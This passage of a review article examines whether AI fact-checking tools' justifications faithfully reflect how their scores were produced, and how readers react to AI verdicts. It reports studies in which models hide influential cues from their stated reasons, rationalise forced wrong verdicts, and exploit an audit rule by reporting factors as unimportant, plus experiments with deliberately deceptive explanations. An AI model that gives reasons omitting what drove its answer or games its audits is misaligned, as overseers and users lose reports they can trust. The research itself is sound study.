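A model can score low even when its reasons are good, because the measure counts how many of the experts' reasons it found. A valid reason that the experts didn't mention doesn't raise the score. Models are also limited to five reasons, so they can't score above 5/7, or 71%, on cases with seven expert reasons. A useful comparison would be the share of one expert's reasons that a second expert would list.

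A model can give the right answer for poor reasons because the answer contains so little information. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time. A reliability score has more possible values, but many different errors lead to a low one. Poor reasons matter most for new claims, where a superficial cue such as a confident heading may no longer point to the right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained models with a reward that required both the right choice and reasons that matched the experts'. Accuracy on two difficult benchmarks was 3 and 7 percentage points higher than with a reward for the right choice alone.

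### Forcing the text and the score to match

Developers can make the written justification match the score. TRACE does this by giving the finished score to the model that writes the justification. Kong and colleagues instead adjust a model's internal activations so that its explanation agrees with its verdict, then remove passages that contradict the verdict. On RAW-FC, the average misleadingness rating fell from 1.90 to 1.79.

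The alternative is to derive the score from the text by having the model only list claims and using a fixed rule to turn them into a score. The share of supported atomic claims works this way. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested a more elaborate rule for deciding whether unfamiliar programs are malicious. The task differs from fact-checking but has the same structure. The model reads technical evidence about a program and lists claims about its behaviour, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Choi set a weight for each category in advance, and each severity has a multiplier. The score is calculated by multiplying each claim's weight by its multiplier and adding up the results.

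Here is an invented program with three claims, using the real weights and multipliers:

| Claim listed by the model | Category weight | Severity multiplier | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses functions that can inject code into other programs | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| It may start automatically with the computer | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| It has a trusted publisher's signature | −1.5 | 0.75 | −1.125 |
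| Total | | | 3.625 |

Choi chose the cutoffs separately for each model, using a development set. For GLM-5.2, a score below 3.025 counts as benign and a score of 6.05 or higher counts as malicious, so this program is "suspicious". For Gemini 2.5 Flash, any score below 6.1 counts as benign, so the same three claims make the program "benign".

With this design, anyone who has the list and the rule can recover the score exactly. Choi recomputed 9,456 archived verdicts and got the same result every time, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. A developer can also change the rule and rescore old cases without running the model again. When Choi applied the evaluated rule to cases that the system's default rule had also scored, the two rules agreed on only 49.5% of the verdicts. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on the chosen weights and cutoffs, even though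 the calculation is exact.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the claims are true, and Choi didn't have experts check them. In an optional second step, the model marks each claim as supported, uncertain or unsupported, but the tested rule doesn't use these marks. A claim marked "unsupported" still adds its full points, so the verdict can contradict the marks.

The scores may also change between runs, because the model may list different claims. Across ten runs with three models, the rule gave the same verdict every time for 50–86% of programs, depending on the model and type of program. When the models gave their verdicts directly, the range was 63–93%.

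Direct verdicts were also more accurate for all six models in the main comparison, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. They stayed ahead even when Choi used the test answers to pick the best cutoffs, so poor cutoffs don't explain the gap. The prompts and output formats also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. But a fixed list of categories and weights may leave out information that a model can use when judging the evidence as a whole.

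The same trade-off would apply to a fact-checking tool with such a rule. If the model wrongly lists "commutes are 40% shorter" as supported, all four parts of the bus-lane claim pass and the score is 100%. Anyone who repeats the calculation from that list will also get 100%.

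## Does the justification report what produced the score?

Suppose a tool gives a *National Enquirer* article a reliability score of 20%, with the justification "The story relies on a single anonymous source and cites no documents." Both statements are true, and both support a low score. Then someone pastes in the same article under the name of *The New York Times*, and the score is 80%. The sourcing is the same, so the 60-point difference comes from the outlet's name, which the justification doesn't mention.

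This example is invented, but Liao and Cao found an even larger effect when they swapped outlets' names on screenshots of the same article. The justification in the example is true and coherent but not faithful, because it leaves out a factor that helped produce the score. A justification can also be false but faithful, for example if a model gives the Canberra claim 95% because it has wrongly learned that Canberra overtook Sydney, and the justification gives that reason.

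Asking the model for its reasons only produces more text of the same kind, which is why the keywords that Loru and colleagues collected are weak evidence of how models rate outlets. Researchers have to experiment on the model instead. They mostly use four tests:

| Test | What researchers do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed input | Change one detail and look for it in the text | Whether the text leaves out something that mattered |
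| Altered reasoning | Cut or corrupt the analysis that comes before the answer | Whether the answer depends on the text |
| Forced verdict | Fix a wrong verdict or score and have a model write the reasons | Whether the text would defend an error |
| Prediction | Have an observer use the text to predict the model's answers to similar questions | Whether the text carries information about how the model decides |

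### Changing a detail and looking for it in the text

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as the supposed opinion of an expert. The hints changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

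*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and extends the test to 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of several hints towards a wrong answer. A written hint made the model switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor. The professor hint is probably the closer parallel to citing a respected newspaper.

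These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A second grading method, which counted any mention of the professor, raised the 53.9% to 97.3%. But a model can mention that a professor favours B and then present B as the result of its own analysis, so mentioning the professor doesn't necessarily mean admitting that the hint influenced the answer.

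Users of a fact-checking tool often see only the final reply. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. However, the prompt only told them to select an answer, so there was little reason for the replies to include an explanation.

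In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did ask models to explain their choices briefly. Six models chose the better of two answers to a factual question or the better of two stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the two texts, such as "written by a human expert", and then swapped them. The third column below shows how much the swap changed the share of cases in which the model chose the first text.

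| Judge and task | Labels | Shift in choices | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Expert or unknown author | 18 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | Human or AI author | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | 3 points | 46% |

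Some of these labels could be relevant, since an expert or a reputable outlet may deserve more trust. But in the first three rows, someone reading the reasons would almost never learn that the label had mattered. The last row shows the opposite error. Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, though it barely affected the choice.

The mention rates cover all the explanations, including those for choices that the label didn't change, so even a faithful judge would usually score below 100%. That can't explain a rate of 0% alongside a shift of 71 points. The models are old, though, and each result rests on only 100 pairs of texts. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a smaller study that included Gemini 2.5 Flash, also found that labels shifted verdicts and that the stated reasons never mentioned the labels.

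A tool that searches the web can pick up such cues from the pages it reads. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI agents as judges and inserted notes about the work they were judging. A note that stated a verdict as fact swayed the agents far more than one that asked them to check for a problem. The effect was largest when the note cited an expert, and grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". On four of five datasets, notes claiming the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming it had succeeded. A web page that confidently calls a true claim a hoax might sway a fact-checking tool in a similar way.

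Developers testing a tool also need a control, because scores can change between runs or when any text is added. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) includes a placebo cue and measures cues' effects on the decision and the explanation separately. Suppose changing the outlet's name moves the score by more than 10 points for 80 of 200 articles, and a placebo does so for 12. The name then accounts for roughly 68 of the 80 changes. If only 8 of the 80 justifications mention the outlet, roughly 60 leave out something that affected the score.

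### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that this kind of test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of small computations, so an explanation of a few sentences has to leave most of them out.

Researchers gave three small models hints, and in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting. So some of the reasoning that omitted the hint had still contributed to the answer.

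A hint can also affect the score through the model's reasoning. An outlet's name might lead a model to look harder for weak sourcing, and finding some might lower the score. The justification would then correctly report the weak sourcing as a cause but omit the outlet's name, which prompted the search. Zaman and Srivastava find some evidence that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint.

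They also argue that models mention hints more often if they get more chances. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. More chances made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker. For the professor hint, they conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. But this measure is generous, because a user normally sees only one response. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

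The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a rationalisation, but it matters less to someone using a score. If the justification mentions only the anonymous source, a reader will expect the same article to get the same score under any outlet's name, whatever the reason for the omission.

### Altering the reasoning

If a model writes an analysis before it gives a score, researchers can change the analysis and see whether the score changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on a 175-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there.

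In one question, 30% of a population owned at least one television, and 24% of those people owned at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% in its written reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% and no longer gave the right answer, so it had clearly used that reasoning.

The effect of the reasoning varied widely between tasks. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time for algebra problems, but less than 10% for three sets of science questions. On the easiest of these sets, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning. Larger models also tended to depend less on their reasoning. When a claim is easy for a strong model to judge, its analysis may therefore have little effect on the score, even if the model writes the analysis before the score.

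An unused analysis may still be faithful, since reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer could correctly describe how it got there, as Lanham and colleagues note. An analysis that passes the test may still be incomplete, because the model may have used the outlet's name as well as everything it wrote. The test isn't needed for tools that give the score first, because text that comes after a score can't have produced it.

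### TRACE: one model scores, another explains

TRACE's second model justifies a score that the first model has already produced. It has no special training for the task, and its prompt tells it to act as an expert analyst and justify a "given reliability score". It receives no information about how the first model produced the score.

With this design, the justification can be faithful only by luck. Suppose one scoring model gives an article 0.3 because it is full of misspellings, and another gives it 0.3 because its main claim is false. The second model receives the same input in both cases:

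P(justification | article, score)

This input doesn't distinguish the two causes, so the second model can't adapt its reasons to them. If it writes that the main claim is false, that explains one score but not the other.

Chandra and colleagues try to connect the two models by giving both the same criteria, such as factual accuracy and transparent evidence. But nobody used these criteria to set the first model's training scores, so that model may not apply them.

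When the researchers altered the first model's score, the second model's justification matched the altered score in 89% of cases, which they interpreted as alignment. But the second model can't distinguish whether a score of 0.8 is a correct output from the first model, a mistake by that model or a number the researchers made up. If it treats real errors like the altered scores, about 89 of every 100 badly wrong scores will come with justifications that match them.

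A second model that rejected wrong scores would protect users better, but it would do worse on this test. Developers could let the model reject scores, then measure how often it rejects altered scores and how often it rejects correct ones. Chandra and colleagues call the justifications post hoc and acknowledge that they haven't formally tested faithfulness.

### When a model has to defend a wrong verdict

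Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, ran a similar test on LLaDA-8B, a single model that produces both the verdict and the justification. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, taking into account everything it has already filled in on either side. The verdict and the justification can therefore influence each other.

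The model received real-world claims from AVeriTeC along with evidence, and had to fill in a verdict (supported or refuted) and a justification of about 48 tokens. It settled on the verdict within the first few steps, long before it finished the justification, even when the prompt put the justification first.

Making the model wait didn't help:

| Share of the text that had to come before the verdict | Accuracy |
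|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The model often had the right verdict early, then reversed it as mistakes built up in the justification. The 25% delay was probably harmless because the first tokens were mostly formatting.

Devasier then filled in the wrong verdict and had the model write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it rationalised the error through faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or in some other way (6%). Another language model sorted the justifications into these categories.

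Devasier then ran the reverse test, keeping the corrupted justifications and having the model fill in only the verdict. Words such as "true" and "unsupported" were masked because they would reveal the answer. The model's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received the justifications written by the dataset's human annotators instead.

One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett became a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The corrupted justification gave the date as September 26, although the evidence contained no dates. The model rejected the claim when given this justification.

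The model's accuracy of 57.3% is about 14 percentage points lower than a program would have scored by always answering "refuted". The model was right about 17.2% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones, which implies that about 71% of the claims were refuted.

A justification can thus be both a rationalisation and a cause. The model writes it to fit a verdict it has already chosen, and the text then affects whether the model keeps that verdict. An ordinary model normally outputs the score and the justification one after the other, so only the earlier one can influence the later one. But a tool that scores a claim, writes a justification and then reconsiders the score in light of it could create the same two-way influence.

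This study tested one model with 8 billion parameters, which gave short justifications for one of two possible verdicts. It didn't use numerical scores, so it can't show whether a model would defend a score of 75% when the right score is 60%. When the study forced a verdict, the model would usually have chosen the other one, so it may find its own mistakes easier to defend than forced verdicts.

### When does a model compute its confidence?

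LLaDA settled on its verdicts early, and ordinary models seem to form their confidence early too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence only when prompted for it, or forms an estimate while answering and reports it later.

The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B as it answered trivia questions. The model can use only the text so far, so at the line break right after its answer, it has no information that a question about confidence will follow. Its activations at that point already contained a confidence estimate. When they replaced these activations with ones from a question where the model had been less confident, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

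The researchers also prevented the step that produces the number from using parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer changed the number in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did, while blocking the line break changed it in up to 21%. The model seems to gather the information by the end of the answer and retrieve it when it writes the number. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of measures based on the answer's token probabilities.

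This is evidence that a model doesn't make up its stated confidence on the spot. If the model has largely formed its estimate by the end of the answer, the reasons it writes afterwards may describe that estimate correctly, but they didn't produce it.

In their main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues told the model not to write any reasoning, so the results don't show what happens when a long analysis comes before the confidence score. They got broadly similar results with a scale from 0 to 100 and with a reasoning model, though in the reasoning model the information was also spread across the written reasoning. They consider the mechanism they identified the main way the model produces the score, but not necessarily the only one. They studied models' confidence in their own answers, and a model that scores a user's claim may work differently.

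A model's activations can contain more information about its accuracy than the number it states, as Miao and Ungar's probes suggested. In the small Gemma model that Cacioli later trained, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, while a probe of a middle layer reached 0.837. Even a faithful explanation of such a model's stated number would leave out much of the information about accuracy in its activations.

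### Do explanations help people predict the model?

The strongest case for models' explanations comes from testing whether they help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should do this. They also point out that this test still works as models get better at resisting hints, whereas tests that use hints become less informative.

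A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which in this study is another model, then sees a slightly different patient and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

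If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. By topic, the average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes diagnosis.

An explanation could help without being faithful, by suggesting a sensible rule that the model probably follows. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by models from other families, which had given the same answer. A model's own explanations helped slightly more in all five families. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, and for Claude 4.5 models it was 30.2% and 28.0%.

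Across the five families, outsiders' explanations provided about 88–95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from what another capable model could guess from the question and the answer. The remainder is small but consistent, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack. Part of this advantage may come from models' access to their hidden reasoning, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had it.

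Between roughly 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, and swerving and killing four women. It drove straight on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Like the missing outlet name, the sex of the victims affected the model's answer, but its explanation cited only the principle.

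People seem to benefit from explanations too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations made human participants more accurate and more confident in their predictions. The explanations also reduced participants' tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions.

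The choice of new questions would also matter when testing a fact-checking tool. The justification about the anonymous source might help readers predict how the score changes if the article names its source, but it would mislead them about how the score changes if the article appears under another outlet's name. If a test included only the first kind of change, the justification would look faithful. Developers would also have to adapt the measure, since the main experiments had only two possible answers. For a numerical score, they could compare how many points readers' predictions are off with and without the justification.

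### Asking how much each factor counted

Written reasons seldom specify how much each factor mattered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, have models give each part of the input an importance from 0 to 1. To check these numbers, they replace one part at a time and count how often the answer changes. The accuracy of a report is:

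accuracy = 1 − average of (reported importance − observed share of changed answers)²

Here is an invented example for a tool that gives a verdict on an article, with three replacements for each factor:

| Factor | Reported importance | Verdicts that changed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet's name | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.81 |
| Study cited in the article | 0.8 | 2 of 3 | 0.02 |
| Headline | 0.1 | 0 of 3 | 0.01 |

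The average squared error is 0.28, so the report scores 0.72. Unlike a paragraph of reasons, this calculation makes the mistake about the outlet easy to find.

Five recent models, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 0.965 on arithmetic problems, 0.783 on questions about several passages, 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 on questions that need unstated reasoning steps. Even a program that reported 0.5 for every factor would always score at least 0.75, because it could never be off by more than 0.5. The models averaged less than that on the questions about stereotypes and the questions that need unstated steps.

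Changing one factor at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. If an outlet's name affects the score only when the sourcing is weak, changing the name on a well-sourced article will not reveal that effect.

Every check requires another run of the model, so developers may want to check only the factors that the model reports as important. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can reward a model for leaving factors out, because a factor reported as unimportant is less likely to be checked. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its reward under such a rule reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they did. Setting aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report brought truthful reporting back to about 98%. Real models also exploited the rule when the researchers spelled out the rewards, but much less when the models had to work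 out the best strategy themselves. The developers of a fact-checking tool should therefore keep testing the effect of outlets' names, even if the justifications never mention them.

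## What do lay readers do with a score and its justification?

People rely on an AI system appropriately if they accept its judgement when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong judgement is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Average agreement with the system hides the difference. Suppose three readers see the same 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong, and each reader accepts 80 of them:

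| Reader | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68% |
| C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |

Reader B accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, so whether B accepts a verdict is unrelated to whether it is right. B and C would both do better by accepting every verdict, which would make 80% of their decisions correct. Researchers therefore have to include AI mistakes in their experiments and measure people's responses to them separately.

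Researchers can ask readers how likely the AI is to be right, then test those estimates for calibration and discrimination, as they would test a model's scores. Asking for an estimate makes sense because readers don't simply accept or reject a score of 70%.

### Can readers tell when a model is right?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. All three models are now old.

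With the models' ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance (0.50) at telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, in that the models' own confidence matched their actual accuracy much better than readers' estimates did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. In the university's announcement of the study (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

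The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The team chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, which gave hard ones more weight than usual, and the models got only 50–63% of the chosen questions right. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have been too confident. But this doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

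In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. The wording of the uncertainty also affected readers' confidence, and matching that wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

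Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to answer them, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. The models were right about half the time overall, so participants tended to overrule answers that were more likely to be wrong, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones.

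### AI fact-checks of news headlines

An AI fact-check can also fail to help because of what it says. In DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2,159 people in the United States saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants reported whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Within both groups, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, some always saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to see ChatGPT's. The version of ChatGPT was 3.5. The main measure was:

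discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

| Fact-checks | Change in discernment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, always shown | −4.5 points | −10.0 to 0.9 |
| ChatGPT's, shown on request | −0.3 points | −5.5 to 5.0 |
| Written by people | +18.1 points | 12.0 to 24.0 |

ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines: it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

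The human fact-checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines (by 15.6 points), but ChatGPT confirmed only three of those headlines. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI.

ChatGPT's fact-checks had a small effect on average, but they also had two harmful effects. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about them. The second result rests on only two headlines, so it may partly reflect something unusual about them. Another plausible explanation is that ChatGPT's uncertain replies often contained phrases like "It is possible that", which someone who doubted a headline could take as mild support. A reliability score of 50% might have the same effect on a reader who assumed a claim was false.

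Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had labeled false. The fact-checks may not have caused this difference, because people may have looked mostly at headlines they already found believable.

### What changes with a newer model

When a model can look up recent news, its verdicts are more useful and people's trust moves in the right direction. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested chatbots that used GPT-5.1 with live web search, in two experiments with 705 participants in total. People rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot began its first reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and cited its sources.

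Trust rose for true headlines and fell for false ones. Each chatbot had a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and could use only news sites with the same leaning, but even chatbots with the opposite leaning to the participant's changed people's minds. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from the participant's own views, where a politically distant chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did.

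The result differs from that of the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment, probably because the newer chatbot could check the news, though people also had to talk to it instead of just reading a note. He and colleagues compared each person's first and second ratings, so some of the change may come from participants feeling they ought to reconsider.

Their results still include the earlier problem, since trust also changed significantly when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people don't seem to have become much better at resisting the remaining mistakes.

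Accurate help may also leave people no better at judging news by themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake. Participants discussed some of the pairs with GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Their accuracy on those pairs rose by 21% on average. After each session they judged new pairs without help, and by week 4 their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower than in the first week.

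Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as growing dependence on the AI. However, participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, and their accuracy on those items didn't change significantly. This suggests that people weren't learning to spot fakes, but it is weaker evidence that they were losing the ability. Before the experiment, the team had also removed the six items that the AI got wrong, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the AI misleads people.

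### A label beside other people's opinions

On social media, readers often see what other people think of a claim before they judge it. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with 40 health headlines, half of them true. Participants saw the judgements of earlier participants and of one fictional "expert" who was wrong half the time. Some also saw an AI label of "real" or "fake", with no explanation and no information about the AI's accuracy.

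In the first two experiments, which had 201 and 208 participants in their main phases, the label greatly improved people's ability to separate true headlines from false ones, by 1.04 and 1.15 standard deviations. The label was always right in these experiments, so the gains are an upper limit on what a label can do.

The third experiment had 373 participants in its main phase and used labels that were sometimes wrong. One group saw labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 80% accurate on these headlines, and another saw labels from a simple classifier that was 55% accurate. These are the effects on the accuracy of people's judgements, in standard deviations:

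| Accuracy of the labels | Effect when the label was right | Effect when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| 55% | +0.29 | −0.46 |

People were right a little more than half the time without AI, so one standard deviation is close to 50 percentage points. A wrong label lowered their accuracy by roughly 20 points or more, and a correct one raised it by 11 to 15. Lu and colleagues conclude that people couldn't tell correct labels from wrong ones.

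The overall effect depends on the mix of right and wrong labels:

overall effect = share of right labels × benefit − share of wrong labels × harm

For the better AI, this gives 0.80 × 0.23 − 0.20 × 0.41 = 0.10, which matches the overall effect the researchers measured. For the weaker one, it gives 0.55 × 0.29 − 0.45 × 0.46 = −0.05. On these figures, labels have to be right more than about 61–64% of the time to help overall. The threshold would be higher for readers who know the subject, because they gain less from a right label and lose just as much from a wrong one if they believe it. A tool that is accurate on average could fall below the threshold on unfamiliar topics.

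The AI had more influence than the supposed experts. In the third experiment, the odds of a correct judgement were about 5 times as high when the AI label was right as when it was wrong, compared with about 1.4 times for the experts. These experts had only claimed their expertise. In the second experiment, participants believed that the researchers had verified it, and the experts had more influence, though still less than the AI.

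Part of the AI's influence was indirect, because its labels changed the judgements of earlier participants, which later participants saw. A wrong label could mislead someone directly and also through people who had already believed it. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Do reasons make a wrong verdict more convincing?

Lu and colleagues showed participants only labels, whereas Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also tested labels with explanations in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw an explanation from GPT-3. About half the feedback was deliberately wrong.

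Wrong AI verdicts on headlines were more persuasive with an explanation than without one. They increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones. Neither people's trust in AI nor their scores on a test of reflective thinking reliably protected them from being misled.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

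The trivia results need more caution. In an example in the paper, the "honest" feedback supports the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and the "deceptive" feedback describes it as bright orange. Flight recorders are orange, so the labels are reversed. If the experiment used these labels, some participants were counted as deceived for believing something true.

Deceptive explanations were less credible and had less effect when their reasons didn't support their conclusion. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation called this true because the organisation had announced a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't make the headline true.

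A reader who checks whether the reasons support the verdict can catch some errors, but only when the justification is incoherent. Developers who make a tool's justifications more coherent without making its scores more accurate could remove one of the few warning signs readers have.

The researchers had GPT-3 generate several deceptive explanations for each statement and kept the best, to test deception at its most effective. When a fact-checking tool is wrong by accident, its explanations may be less convincing, although current models write far better than GPT-3.

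### When readers can see the evidence

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations didn't make people significantly more likely to follow wrong advice. The 208 participants each judged eight claims, choosing between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, produced the verdicts and explanations, and half the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and its certainty percentage, and could open two documents that the model had used as evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

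| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, and all three groups did about equally well. They said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, adds that people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

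Access to the evidence probably explains why these participants did better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because every participant had that access. Participants could also choose "do more research" without doing any. People who need an answer immediately might be more likely to accept a wrong verdict than these participants, 36% of whom did so.

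The certainty percentage may have helped too. People used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was below. Yet they reported using the percentage in only 31% of their decisions. They may not have noticed its influence, or the claims with high certainty may have been easier to judge. The study used eight claims, too few to tell which explanation is right.

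People read less of the evidence when they saw an explanation. Without one, 83% of participants opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55–57% of those who saw an explanation. The difference did no measurable harm in this experiment. Reading less might do more harm when the explanation is good enough to discourage people from opening any documents.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

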